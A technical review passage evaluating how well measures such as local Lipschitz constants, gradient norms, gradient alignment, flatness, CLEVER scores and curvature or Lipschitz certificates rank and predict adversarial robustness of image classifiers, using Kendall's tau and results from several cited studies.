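Kendall's rank correlation, written τ, compares networks two at a time. A pair agrees if the network with the higher score also has the higher robust accuracy, and disagrees if it has the lower one. For n networks,

$$\tau = \frac{\text{agreeing pairs} - \text{disagreeing pairs}}{n(n-1)/2}$$

τ is 1 if the score and robust accuracy order every pair of networks the same way, −1 if they order every pair in opposite ways, and close to 0 if they are unrelated. A robust network should have a low slope, so a perfect ranking by slope gives −1. If there are no ties, a τ of −0.4 means that 70% of pairs are in the expected order, compared with 50% by chance.

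The rank correlation τ uses only the order within each pair of networks, so a pair with 48.1% and 48.2% robust accuracy counts as much as a pair with 0% and 50%. If a set contains many ordinary networks, any score that tells them apart from robust ones will have a strong τ, even if it can't rank the robust ones.

### Steepness across ten training settings

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, tested the local Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of output change to input change within the ball. For each of n test images, they searched the ball for the point x′ with the largest ratio, then averaged the results:

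$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\max_{\|x_i'-x_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;\frac{\|f(x_i)-f(x_i')\|_1}{\|x_i-x_i'\|_\infty}$$

The search takes ten gradient steps, about as much computation as a ten-step PGD attack, and like the attack it can miss the maximum. The constant measures steepness, not linearity, so an exactly linear network with a steep slope scores worse than a curved network whose outputs hardly move.

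The theory behind this choice assumes that each output changes by at most 1 within distance r of an image, and that the correct class leads every other class by at least 2 at the image itself. Within that distance, the correct class can lose at most 1 and another class can gain at most 1, so no other class can overtake it. Yang and colleagues prove that a function with both properties exists whenever images of different classes are at least 2r apart, and they build it from the distances to the nearest image of each class. The two closest CIFAR-10 training images from different classes differ by 0.212 in at least one pixel value, nearly seven times the usual ε of 0.031, so in principle a smooth function can classify all of these images correctly and robustly. However, the proof requires a large lead as well as outputs that change slowly, and the Lipschitz constant measures only how fast the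 outputs change.

The table gives their results under ten-step PGD, at ε = 0.031 for CIFAR-10 and ε = 0.005 for Restricted ImageNet, which contains only some of ImageNet's classes. Robust self-training here means training on a weighted sum of the losses on clean and attacked images, where λ weights the loss on attacked images. In TRADES, β weights the penalty on output changes.

| Training | CIFAR-10, Lipschitz constant | CIFAR-10, robust accuracy | Restricted ImageNet, Lipschitz constant | Restricted ImageNet, robust accuracy |
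|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 425.71 | 0.00% | 32,228.51 | 7.89% |
| Gradient penalty | 28.53 | 21.32% | 886.75 | 62.14% |
| LLR | 94.68 | 22.05% | 4,795.66 | 52.62% |
| Robust self-training, λ = 0.5 | 20.67 | 39.58% | 451.57 | 79.24% |
| Robust self-training, λ = 1 | 23.15 | 40.89% | 355.43 | 79.69% |
| Robust self-training, λ = 2 | 23.80 | 41.75% | 394.40 | 81.41% |
| Adversarial training | 26.23 | 43.51% | 287.97 | 82.25% |
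| TRADES, β = 1 | 28.01 | 43.66% | 2,144.66 | 79.90% |
| TRADES, β = 3 | 22.42 | 46.63% | 396.67 | 82.28% |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 13.05 | 48.58% | 200.90 | 82.13% |

Yang and colleagues conclude that the constant is mostly correlated with robust accuracy. Across all ten settings it is, but much of the correlation comes from the first three rows. Without those rows, τ changes considerably. They also tested two networks on MNIST, and the τ values calculated from all four sets of results are:

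| Data and network | All ten settings | Without the first three |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, smaller network | −0.33 | +0.33 |
| MNIST, larger network | −0.91 | −0.81 |
| CIFAR-10 | −0.47 | +0.05 |
| Restricted ImageNet | −0.60 | −0.24 |

Among the seven most robust CIFAR-10 networks, the constant puts 11 of 21 pairs in the wrong order, so it is no better than guessing. On the larger MNIST network, it ranks the same seven settings almost perfectly.

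Some of the ranking errors are large. On Restricted ImageNet, the gradient-penalty network has less than half the Lipschitz constant of TRADES with β = 1, but its robust accuracy is 18 points lower. On CIFAR-10, the same two methods have nearly equal constants (28.53 and 28.01), yet TRADES has twice the robust accuracy. Based on these average constants, an attack at ε = 0.031 can reduce the correct class's lead by at most about 0.9 for either method. The difference in robust accuracy must therefore come from the size of the leads, variation between images or errors in the search.

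A network can also be too smooth. On the smaller MNIST network, TRADES with β = 6 gave the lowest constant of all ten settings, 2.87, but the lowest robust accuracy of the seven robust settings, 93.68%. The network's clean accuracy had fallen to 97.54%, about two points below most of the other settings.

These results are for particular training runs, not for each method at its best. The LLR network's 22.05% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 is less than half what Qin and colleagues reported for LLR under a similar attack. The network's high clean accuracy of 91.44% suggests that the linearity penalty was weak.

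### When a single training method changes

Yang and colleagues also retrained some of these networks with dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. The Lipschitz constant did much better here. On CIFAR-10:

| Training | Lipschitz constant, without and with dropout | Robust accuracy, without and with dropout |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 26.23, 31.59 | 43.51%, 43.07% |
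| Robust self-training, λ = 2 | 23.80, 34.45 | 41.75%, 40.24% |
| TRADES, β = 3 | 22.42, 14.69 | 46.63%, 49.01% |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 13.05, 8.13 | 48.58%, 52.32% |

The constant and robust accuracy always moved in opposite directions, including for the same four methods on SVHN. Across the eight CIFAR-10 networks in this table, τ is −0.79. Across the seven networks above, it is +0.05, even though the two sets share four networks. A rank correlation from so few networks depends heavily on which ones the researchers included.

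### Simpson's paradox

A trend that holds within every group can vanish or reverse in the combined data, which statisticians call Simpson's paradox. Suppose one training method produces three networks with Lipschitz constants of 10, 12 and 14 and robust accuracies of 46%, 44% and 42%. Another method produces constants of 20, 22 and 24 and accuracies of 52%, 50% and 48%. Within each method, networks with lower constants are more robust, so τ is −1. But every network from the second method has a higher constant and a higher accuracy than every network from the first. Across all six networks, the one with the higher constant has the higher accuracy in nine pairs and the lower accuracy in six, so τ is +0.2.

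Someone could rely on the constant to choose between two networks from the first method, but would usually choose the wrong one when comparing networks from different methods.

### A test on 1,344 networks

Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Fantastic Robustness Measures*, carried out a much larger test. They trained 1,344 networks on CIFAR-10, varying eight settings:

- the architecture (a ResNet-18 and two WideResNets);
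- the training method (ordinary training, adversarial training, TRADES or MART);
- the number of attack steps in training (one or ten);
- the optimiser, with or without a technique that also perturbs the weights;
- the batch size;
- data augmentation;
- extra training data;
- early stopping.

They measured robust accuracy under ten-step PGD at 8/255 and compared it with more than twenty measures, all calculated on the training images.

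Their main target was the robust generalisation gap rather than robust accuracy. The gap is robust accuracy on training images minus robust accuracy on test images, and it can be a poor guide to robust accuracy. A network that resists attacks on 100% of training images and 55% of test images has a gap of 45 points, while one that resists attacks on 60% and 55% has the same robust test accuracy but a gap of 5 points. An ordinary network that fails on every attacked training and test image has a gap of zero, which would count as perfect.

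The table shows both targets. The probability margin is the probability of the correct class minus that of the strongest rival, averaged over images.

| Measure on training images | τ with test robust accuracy | τ with the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Local Lipschitz constant | −0.40 | −0.23 |
| Input gradient norm, clean images | −0.17 | −0.42 |
| Input gradient norm, PGD examples | −0.38 | −0.34 |
| Probability margin, clean images | −0.14 | 0.24 |
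| Probability margin, PGD examples | 0.60 | 0.79 |
| Cross-entropy loss, PGD examples | −0.58 | −0.78 |

The local Lipschitz constant is moderately related to robust accuracy. Ignoring ties, it orders about 70% of pairs of models correctly, while the gradient norm on clean images orders about 58% correctly. The margin under attack orders about 80% correctly, which is expected because it is close to being robust accuracy on a different set of images. Kim and colleagues computed it by running PGD on the training images, and it is positive exactly when the network still classifies the attacked image correctly.

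The gradient norm's negative sign in the gap column means that networks with smaller gradients tend to have larger gaps. A likely reason is overfitting. A network that fits its training images almost perfectly, even under attack, has a loss near zero on them and therefore very small gradients, but the low loss doesn't carry over to new images. Kim and colleagues warn against assuming that a lower gradient norm is always better.

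The Lipschitz constant's correlation with the gap seems to come mainly from including networks that aren't robust. When Kim and colleagues kept only networks with an average loss of at most 1.5 on attacked training images, the Lipschitz constant's τ with the gap went from −0.23 to 0.04, while the gradient norm's strengthened from −0.42 to −0.63. They did not report this comparison for test robust accuracy, so it is unclear how well the Lipschitz constant ranks the robust networks in this set by that accuracy.

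### How the result depends on the training settings

To deal with Simpson's paradox, Kim and colleagues also calculated τ in two other ways. First, they varied one training setting while keeping the other seven the same, and averaged τ over all such groups. Second, they fixed one setting and calculated τ across models that differed in the others.

When only one training setting was changed, the gradient norm had an average τ with test robust accuracy of between −0.26 and −0.74 for seven of the eight settings, and −0.09 for the eighth, early stopping. Across all networks together, τ was −0.17. The gradient norm is therefore usually a better guide to the effect of a single change in training than to the difference between two unrelated networks.

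The local Lipschitz constant is more consistent. Changing one setting gave average correlations from −0.28 to −0.70. Fixing the training method gave −0.45, slightly stronger than the overall −0.40, so differences between training methods don't explain the correlation.

Its strongest result, an average τ of −0.70, came from changing the number of attack steps in training from one to ten. Each group in this comparison has just two networks, so τ within a group can only be 1 or −1, and the average means that the network with the lower constant was more robust in 85% of groups. One-step training often ends in catastrophic overfitting, so the comparison partly tests whether the constant can detect this collapse. In the step-count experiment of Qin and colleagues, γ also separated collapsed networks from working ones.

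Differences in architecture can also hide a relationship between a measure and the gap. For example, the logarithm of the product of the layers' weight norms is roughly 50 to 100 for the ResNet-18 networks and 140 to 200 for one of the WideResNets. Its τ with the gap is 0.18 overall but 0.37 when the architecture is fixed.

Even for the better measures, τ varies widely around its average. The standard deviation of the Lipschitz constant's τ was between 0.44 and 0.72, depending on which training setting changed. A developer who changes one setting can't be sure that the constant and robust accuracy will move in opposite directions.

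### From ranking to prediction

Kim and colleagues also used linear regression on the more robust networks to test how well the measures predict actual values. Each regression combined the average loss on attacked training images with one other measure. They measured the fit by R², the share of the variation between networks that the regression explains.

Every combination explained at least 86% of the variation in the gap. For test robust accuracy, R² was 0.16 with the Lipschitz constant and 0.09 with the gradient norm. The best combination used a measure of how large a random change to the weights must be before accuracy on attacked images falls noticeably. Its R² was only 0.48, so none of these formulas could replace an attack.

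Ten-step PGD is a weak standard for this study because many of the networks had one-step training, and some of those may mask their gradients. Kim and colleagues estimated that running AutoAttack on all of their networks would take at least a year on six GPUs. They compared AutoAttack with ten-step PGD on 30 RobustBench models, and the gaps agreed closely for all but two. That supports their results for the gap, but the two attacks could still rank models in different orders.

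They also tested over 100 RobustBench models for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The gradient norm and several margin measures had a τ of at least 0.25 in absolute value on all three datasets. The target was again the gap, so these results don't show whether the gradient norm correctly ranks the leading models by robust accuracy.

The comparisons by Kim and colleagues and by Yang and colleagues cover how steep networks are but not how linear they are, since neither group measured γ, gradient alignment or the three-point error. The evidence on whether linearity ranks models correctly comes from much smaller experiments.

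### Gradient alignment in two small networks

Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, trained three small convolutional networks on Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale clothing images. One was trained normally, and the other two were trained on a mixture of clean images and 20-step PGD examples, one at ε = 0.1 and the other at ε = 0.2. Durgule measured robust accuracy using 20-step PGD with three random starts.

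| Training | Clean | Robust, ε = 0.1 | Robust, ε = 0.2 | Alignment at the first step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.61% | 0.00% | 0.00% | – |
| PGD at ε = 0.1 | 86.02% | 72.98% | 8.35% | 0.758 |
| PGD at ε = 0.2 | 84.43% | 75.26% | 68.24% | 0.198 |

Alignment here compares the gradients at successive steps of the attack, not at the image and a random nearby point.

One of Durgule's two arguments against judging robustness by the geometry of the loss is that the average loss rose in almost the same way for both robust networks during an attack, reaching 0.388 for one and 0.440 for the other, although their robust accuracies differ by nearly 60 points. But the loss curves come from attacks at ε = 0.1, and the accuracies differ that much only at ε = 0.2. At ε = 0.1 they differ by just 2.3 points, so one would expect similar loss curves. Durgule also recorded attacks at ε = 0.2 but does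 not present those curves. The comparison therefore shows only that a measurement at one radius can't be trusted at twice that radius, and the loss may still reflect robustness at the radius where it is measured.

The argument about alignment is stronger. Ranking the two networks by alignment would give the wrong order at both radii, because the network with much lower alignment is slightly more robust at ε = 0.1 and far more robust at ε = 0.2. The untrained network of Andriushchenko and Flammarion was an earlier example of high alignment without robustness.

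This is still only one pair of networks, and the low alignment has two possible explanations. Durgule suggests that training at the larger radius made the loss flatter near the image, which would make the low cosine harmless. But the loss surface may instead be so uneven that PGD misses adversarial examples, in which case the 68.24% is too high. AutoAttack would help to tell these explanations apart, but Durgule used only PGD.

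Durgule prefers a different measure, the step at which the attack first succeeds, and reports that it separates the networks clearly. This measure is closer to robust accuracy than to geometry, because the share of images on which the attack never succeeds is the accuracy under that attack. At ε = 0.1, where Durgule recorded the steps, the accuracies in the table imply that the attack fails on at least about 85% of correctly classified images in one robust network and 89% in the other, so the step of first success can distinguish the two networks only on a small minority of images.

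### A filter that makes networks less linear

In *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries* (Yue, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the more nonlinear model appears to be more robust. The researchers put a fixed filter in front of ordinary image classifiers. The filter smooths the image by simulating gap junctions, the connections through which light-sensitive cells in the retina pass current to their neighbours.

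Three networks with the filter kept between 43.61% and 68.41% accuracy on greyscale CIFAR-10 images under 30-step PGD at ε = 0.03. Networks with JPEG compression or reduced colour depth instead of the filter kept about 10%. Yue and colleagues report that the filtered model was more nonlinear than models with the other defences, including adversarial training, and suggest that this nonlinearity may explain its robustness.

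Further tests by Yue and colleagues point to gradient masking instead. In the main experiments, the attacker computes gradients for the classifier alone, ignoring the filter. When they rewrote the filter as a neural network and let gradients pass through it, the robustness to FGSM and PGD disappeared. They note that the brain sends no such feedback to the retina, but a real attacker could simulate the filter.

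The filtered ResNet-50 trained with random black and white pixels had already shown a warning sign. Its accuracy was 75.71% under FGSM at ε = 0.015 but 83.09% under PGD at ε = 0.03. PGD takes more steps and had twice the radius here, so it should have reduced accuracy more.

The nonlinearity score has its own problem. Yue and colleagues increase the FGSM step until the label changes, at a step size of ε*, and continue to twice that size. They draw a straight line between the ends of the resulting curve of the correct class's score, and combine the squared gaps between curve and line:

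$$N = \sqrt{\sum_{\varepsilon=0}^{2\varepsilon^*}\big(m(\varepsilon)-n(\varepsilon)\big)^2}$$

Here m(ε) is the actual fall in the score and n(ε) is the fall along the straight line. The range depends on ε*, so N covers a greater distance for a model that withstands larger perturbations. For two models whose scores follow parabolas with the same curvature, doubling ε* multiplies N by about 5.7. A defence can therefore look more nonlinear just because the attack on it is weaker.

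### Flat in the weights, steep in the pixels

Researchers also compare models by flatness, which is easy to confuse with local linearity. A network is at a flat minimum if small changes to its weights hardly affect its loss, whereas local linearity concerns changes to the image.

Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, connect the two through the network's last layer. Its logits are the products of the weights w and the features φ that earlier layers extract from the image, so a change in the features has the same effect as some change in the weights. For cross-entropy, the sharpness of the loss in this layer at one image is

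$$\kappa = \|w\|^2\;\sum_j p_j(1-p_j)\;\sum_i \varphi_i^2$$

Low sharpness, κ, means a flat loss. Walter and colleagues prove that, at a minimum of the loss, low sharpness limits how much a small change to the image can raise the loss, provided the features don't change too quickly. But part of their limit doesn't depend on κ, so the region it guarantees stays bounded even if κ is zero.

The formula also shows why sharpness can't rank models. The middle factor is close to zero whenever the network is confident, whether or not it is right. If a two-class network gives one class 90% probability, multiplying its last-layer weights by five raises that probability to 99.998%. κ then falls by a factor of about 200, even though ‖w‖² is 25 times larger. The predicted label stays the same for any input, so the network's true robust accuracy does not change.

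Walter and colleagues rescaled real networks in this way, by factors from 0.25 to 50. Along the path of a weak attack, larger factors made the loss rise much less at first, but beyond a certain distance it rose sharply. The flat regions were too small to prevent the predicted label from changing.

In the same study, sharpness along ten-step PGD attacks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 rose at first, peaked where the predicted label changed, and fell almost to zero as the attack moved further into the wrong class. Many adversarial examples thus lie in flat regions where the network is confidently wrong.

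A loss that is flat in this sense can still be sensitive to the pixels. When a network is confidently wrong, p_y is near zero, so the correct logit has a coefficient of almost −1 in the formula for the input gradient. The cross-entropy adds almost no curvature there, but the loss can be as steep as the difference between the gradients of the predicted and correct logits. If those logits are also nearly linear, the loss around an adversarial example can be linear, steep and high.

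Whether flatter networks appear more robust depends on how flatness is defined. Among the 1,344 networks of Kim and colleagues, a measure based on the worst small change to the weights had a τ of 0.18 with test robust accuracy, so sharper networks were slightly more robust. Another measure, which averages over random changes to the weights and uses the loss under attack, had a τ of −0.42, so flatter networks were more robust.

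### Ranking images within one network

A measure that can't rank different networks may still be useful for ranking images within one network. In *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection*, Asante, Tetteh and colleagues (2026) use a local stability measure to decide which training images need adversarial examples. They flip, crop or partly erase each image to make an altered copy. The image's score is the change in logits divided by the distance between the two versions. During training, they use PGD to attack only the images with the highest scores.

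They justify this with a theorem that an image can have a very large margin and a very low loss even though the network changes arbitrarily fast nearby. The proof uses a linear classifier whose score for the correct class is A at the image and falls by n for each unit of distance in one direction, while the other class always scores zero. With A = 10, the loss is only 0.00005, but if n is 10,000, a change of length 0.001 makes the two scores equal. The logits are perfectly linear, so neither the margin nor the linearity shows that such a small change is enough.

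On CIFAR-10, adversarial training that attacked only 20% of the images in each batch, chosen by sensitivity, reached 38.49% accuracy under 50-step PGD. Attacking every image gave 36.09%, and choosing images by margin gave 31.92%. The 36.09% is low for full adversarial training on this architecture, and Asante and colleagues did not use AutoAttack. The experiment suggests that sensitivity is a better way to choose training images than margin alone, but it doesn't compare the sensitivity of trained networks with their robust accuracy.

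### A loose bound that still ranks

A measure can rank networks correctly even if its values are far too high. *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* (2025) tests a theoretical bound using small ReLU networks that distinguish the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. The networks all have two hidden layers of 300 units but differ in the rank of their weight matrices, which determines how far each layer can be compressed. The bound was about ten times the measured difference in loss, but it correlated closely with the adversarial robustness gap across the networks.

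This is a favourable case, because the networks share an architecture and a task and differ in one deliberate way. If the bound is ten times too high for every network, the ranking is still correct. Across different architectures, the bound might be five times too high for one network and fifty times too high for another, and the ranking could be wrong even though the bound holds for both.

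## How computed bounds and estimates compare with accuracy under attack

Besides ranking models, some formulas predict what share of images a model will still classify correctly under attack, or how far an attacker must move an image to change its label. Researchers can test both predictions directly by attacking the model.

A mismatch between a computed distance and attack results means different things for certificates and estimates. No attack can succeed within a certified distance, although the true distance to the nearest adversarial example may be much larger. An estimate comes with no proof and can be too high or too low. Attacks can overstate both the true distance and robust accuracy, but can't understate either.

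### Margin divided by gradient length

Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, predict the Euclidean distance an attacker must move an image to change its label. Their prediction is the smallest ratio of the gap between two logits to the length of the difference between their gradients. MALT uses the same ratio to choose which classes to attack. Computing the prediction takes one gradient per class and no search. Multiplying all the logits by 1,000 leaves the prediction unchanged, so the simplest form of gradient masking doesn't affect it.

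The predicted distance to the decision boundary is exact if the logits are linear all the way to the boundary. Otherwise it can be too large or too small. Suppose the margin starts at 5 and initially shrinks at a rate of 5 per unit of distance, so the predicted distance is 1. If the margin at distance t is 5 − 5t − 5t², it reaches zero at 0.62. If it is 5 − 5t + t², it reaches zero at 1.38, and if it is 5 − 5t + 2t², it never reaches zero.

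Etmann and colleagues tested the formula on 16 MNIST networks and a series of ImageNet ResNet-50s, trained with penalties of varying strength on the squared length of the loss gradient. For 1,000 validation images per network, they compared the predicted distance with the distance found by the Carlini-Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest change that alters the label. In the MNIST and ImageNet networks they plot, the predicted and attack distances were highly correlated across images. The median predicted distance also rose with the median attack distance across the ImageNet networks.

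This is good evidence that the gradient at the clean image gives some information about the distance to the boundary, even in a large network. But the test is favourable, because all the networks on each dataset share an architecture and a training method. A high correlation also doesn't mean that the predicted distances are correct.

The paper mainly concerns a different link, between robustness and saliency maps. A saliency map is the gradient of the predicted class's logit with respect to the image, and in robust networks it often looks like the object in the image. Etmann and colleagues measure this resemblance by alignment, the length of the image's component along the gradient. For a linear score w·x with no constant term, alignment equals the distance to the boundary.

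Median alignment rose steadily with robustness in the ImageNet networks, but levelled off after an initial rise in the MNIST networks. To explain the difference, Etmann and colleagues split the gap between the top two logits into a part proportional to the image and a part that comes from the network's constant terms. As the ImageNet networks became more robust, the proportional part grew from about 40% of the gap to almost all of it. In the MNIST networks, it started near 100% and fell below half at about the point where alignment stopped rising. They conclude that robustness and alignment are more closely linked in models that are more linear.

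"Linear" has a narrower meaning in this result than in the rest of the literature on local linearity. A score w·x + b is linear in the usual sense, with γ = 0 for any b, but the link with alignment fails when b is large. The result helps to explain saliency maps, but it is not evidence that a lower γ goes with higher robustness.

### A first-order estimate of robust accuracy

Bai, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks*, predict the robust accuracy of a whole test set. Let A be clean accuracy and A_ε robust accuracy. For the usual pixel-wise attack, their formula is

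$$\frac{A_\varepsilon}{A} \approx 1 - \frac{\varepsilon \cdot \text{average of } \|\nabla_x \ell\|_1}{\ell_{\text{wrong}} - \ell_{\text{all}}}$$

The numerator is the slope term, averaged over the test images. In the denominator, ℓ_all is the average clean loss over all images, and ℓ_wrong is the average over the images the model misclassifies without any attack.

The formula converts a rise in loss into a number of newly misclassified images. Suppose a model classifies 85% of images correctly, with an average loss of 0.2 on those and 1.8 on the rest. Each image that becomes misclassified then adds about 1.6 to the total loss. If the average slope term is 0.2, the predicted rise is enough to flip 0.2/1.6 = 12.5% of the images, leaving 72.5% robust accuracy. The formula gives the same answer, since ℓ_all is 0.44 and the model is predicted to keep 1 − 0.2/(1.8 − 0.44) = 0.853 of its 85% accuracy.

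Bai and colleagues also compute a second version, which uses the actual loss on FGSM examples instead of the straight-line prediction, and they report the smaller of the two results. They call it a lower bound, but the proof holds only in the limit as ε goes to zero, so it is an estimate at any fixed ε.

The formula counts any rise in loss as changed labels, but an attack also raises the loss on images whose labels don't change, which lowers the estimated accuracy. Cross-entropy loss also tends to curve upwards under attack, so the slope at the clean image underestimates the rise in loss, which raises the estimated accuracy. This second error grows faster with ε, so the estimate should start below the accuracy measured under attack and eventually rise above it.

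The experiments show this pattern. The table lists six CIFAR-10 networks by their RobustBench labels and gives each network's robust accuracy at 4/255 as a share of its clean accuracy. The attack is 50-step PGD with two losses.

| Network | Share kept under PGD | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Wang2023Better_WRN-70-16 | 91.04% | 88.65% |
| Zhang2020Geometry | 86.29% | 81.15% |
| Sehwag2020Hydra | 85.61% | 84.35% |
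| Pang2020Boosting | 85.26% | 79.15% |
| Chen2020Efficient | 82.73% | 80.96% |
| Wong2020Fast | 80.68% | 74.60% |

For all 61 networks that Bai and colleagues list, the estimate is below the PGD result, by 0.7 to 3.5 percentage points at 2/255 and by 0.9 to 6.1 points at 4/255. The upper limit that FGSM gives in the same calculation is 1.2 to 4.3 points above the PGD result at 4/255.

The estimate also ranks the networks well. At 4/255, Kendall's τ between the estimate and the PGD result, calculated from the published values, is about 0.78, so the two agree on the order of roughly 89% of pairs. Chen2020Efficient and Pang2020Boosting are one of the misordered pairs, because the estimate's error is over three times as large for Pang2020Boosting. All the misordered pairs differ by at most 2.6 points under PGD.

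This result is much better than those the previous section reported for gradient norms and Lipschitz constants alone, and the set of networks is harder because none of them is an ordinary one. A likely reason is that the formula divides the slope by a difference in losses, so it accounts for how far a typical image is from being misclassified. The comparison has some gaps. The formula predicts the share of clean accuracy that survives, so a model can score well with low clean accuracy. PGD may also miss some adversarial examples. Finally, Bai and colleagues left out one network because its accuracy was far higher under PGD than under AutoAttack. That difference is a sign of gradient masking, and an estimate based on gradients is most likely to fail in such cases.

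At 8/255, the standard radius for CIFAR-10, the estimate is no longer reliable. For some networks it exceeds accuracy under AutoAttack, so it isn't a lower bound there. Bai and colleagues attribute this to the linear approximation of the loss becoming inaccurate at this radius. They suggest checking the estimate without running the full attack, by recomputing it with the loss from a five-step attack in place of the first-order prediction. If the two versions are close, the linear approximation is good enough; otherwise, the five-step version is the better one to use.

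The estimate is appealing because it is fast to compute. For a batch of 100 images on a WideResNet-28-10, computing both the lower and upper limits took 0.55 seconds in total, compared with 401 seconds for AutoAttack.

The same method does much worse against a stronger attacker, who can change some images more than others as long as the root-mean-square change over the test set stays within a limit. With that limit at 1/255, the surviving share under attack ranges only from 93.7% to 97.8% across the 61 networks, but the estimate is too low by 1.9 to 19.9 points. One WideResNet keeps 97.1% and has an estimate of 77.2%, while another network keeps 95.5% and has an estimate of 93.7%. Both estimates are valid lower limits on the attack result, but they rank the WideResNet far below the other network even though it keeps a larger share under attack.

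### CLEVER and gradient masking

A single gradient can't show whether the network gets steeper further from the image. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, address this with CLEVER, a score that uses the steepest gradient anywhere near the image. Let g_j be the gap between the logit of the predicted class, c, and the logit of class j. If the gradient of g_j never exceeds L_j within a radius R of the image, the gap shrinks by at most L_j per unit of distance. An attacker therefore has to move the image by at least

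$$\min_{j \neq c}\; \min\left(\frac{g_j(x)}{L_j},\; R\right)$$

*Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) explains that the norm used to measure the perturbation determines which norm to use for the gradient. When each pixel may change by up to a fixed amount, L_j is the largest L1 norm of the gradient. When the perturbation is measured by Euclidean distance, L_j is the largest Euclidean norm of the gradient.

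With the true L_j, this is a certificate. But finding it means solving a worst-case problem over the whole region, so CLEVER estimates L_j from random samples. It draws batches of points near the image, computes the gradient of g_j at each point, and keeps the largest gradient norm from each batch. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, allows only three families of distributions for such maxima. CLEVER fits one of them, the reverse Weibull, which has a highest possible value, and uses that value as its estimate of L_j.

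For example, an image might have a margin of 2 and sampled gradient norms of up to 8. If the fitted curve ends at 10, the score is 2/10 = 0.2. But if a narrow region that no sample reached has gradient norms of 40, the guaranteed distance is 2/40 = 0.05. Random sampling in thousands of dimensions is a poor way to find such regions, for the same reason that random noise hardly affects a linear classifier that FGSM fools completely.

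Goodfellow objected to this gap between an estimate and a proof, which *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) calls a soundness problem. His other point, about gradient masking, is more damaging in practice because masking makes the sampled gradients small, which gives a small L_j and a large "safe" distance. CLEVER can therefore overestimate robustness most for the models that gradient-based attacks also fail to break.

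In an extreme case, a model rounds each pixel value before classifying the image. Its output is constant between the rounding points, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Every sampled gradient norm is therefore zero, and the score is as large as R allows, even though an attacker can change the label by pushing pixel values over the rounding points.

A follow-up paper, *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018), comes closest to answering this criticism. It extends the score to networks that apply a non-differentiable transformation to their input, including some defences that mask gradients, and adds a second-order version for twice-differentiable networks. The first extension handles the rounding example, where the evaluator knows which step hides the gradient. It doesn't help when training has produced a misleading surface, as in catastrophic overfitting, because there is no separate step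 to work around. Like the original score, the second-order version estimates its bounds with extreme value theory, so it isn't a certificate.

The follow-up reports that CLEVER scores agree well with the distances that strong attacks find, which supports using the score as a rough guide for the networks tested. The score is too high for an image if a strong attack succeeds at a smaller distance. If the attack needs a larger distance, the score may be right, or the score and the attack may both have missed the same steep region.

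### Where a certificate and an attack meet

Singla and Feizi's curvature certificate, from 2020, replaces sampling with a proven limit on curvature. It applies to networks with smooth activations. Let g be the gap between the predicted logit and a rival's, and let K be a proven limit on the curvature of g in any direction. The certificate comes from the problem

$$\min_{\delta}\; \tfrac{1}{2}\|\delta\|_2^2 + \eta\, g(x+\delta)$$

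where η is a positive number that the method chooses. At the nearest point of the decision boundary, g is zero, so the expression there equals half the squared distance to the boundary. The minimum can't be larger than that, so it gives a lower bound on the distance for every η.

Finding the minimum is usually as hard as finding the best attack. But if η is less than 1/K, the squared term curves upwards more strongly than ηg can curve downwards, so the whole expression is convex and gradient descent reliably finds the minimum. If the minimum is at a point on the decision boundary, that point is an adversarial example at exactly the certified distance, and no closer one exists.

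This happens when K times the distance to the boundary is less than the length of the gradient of g at the boundary, so that the gradient cannot change by more than its own length on the way there. For a boundary 0.5 away and a gradient of length 2, any K below 4 is enough. K has to be a proven limit on the curvature, so if the true curvature is 1 but the layer-by-layer calculation gives a limit of 20, the certified distance is less than 0.5 even though the network is almost linear.

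In the MNIST networks from the third section, the certificate matched the attack result less than half as often with four layers as with two. A lower certificate for a deeper network may therefore reflect a looser bound on curvature as much as lower robustness.

### Local Lipschitz bounds beside PGD

The same question applies to certificates that limit slope instead of curvature. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2025) computes a proven local Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast the logits can change within a chosen Euclidean distance of an input. The basic method for getting such a limit multiplies the largest stretching factors of all the layers, and it usually gives far too high a value.

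The algorithm goes through the network one layer at a time. For each unit, it works out the range of values the unit can receive from inputs in the region, then uses that range to find the smallest and largest slopes of the unit's activation function. It then solves a small optimisation problem that combines these slopes with the layer's weights, and passes the result on to the next layer. If no ReLU in a layer can switch on or off within the region, the layer is exactly linear there, and the algorithm merges it with the next one. In a smaller region, more of the network is provably linear and the limit is tighter.

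In a random 30-layer network with five inputs, the limit was about 85,000 for a region of radius 1/5 and 0.009 for a radius of 1/25. At the smallest radius, 1/3,125, it equalled the size of the derivative at the centre, about 0.0015, which is the lowest a valid limit can be.

Xu and Sivaranjani compared Lipschitz bounds with attack results for two MNIST networks with the same architecture of three 128-unit hidden layers. One was trained normally, and the other with a penalty on the derivatives of its outputs. The bounds below are averages over 20 points, and the failure rates are for 40-step PGD on the test set, with the radius measured in Euclidean distance.

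| Radius | Ordinary: Lipschitz limit | Ordinary: PGD failures | Penalised: Lipschitz limit | Penalised: PGD failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/256 | 17.5 | 1.95% | 7.4 | 1.87% |
| 1/64 | 41.3 | 2.04% | 35.9 | 1.90% |
| 1/16 | 71.7 | 2.48% | 55.5 | 1.97% |
| 1/2 | 78.7 | 9.65% | 60.0 | 4.25% |

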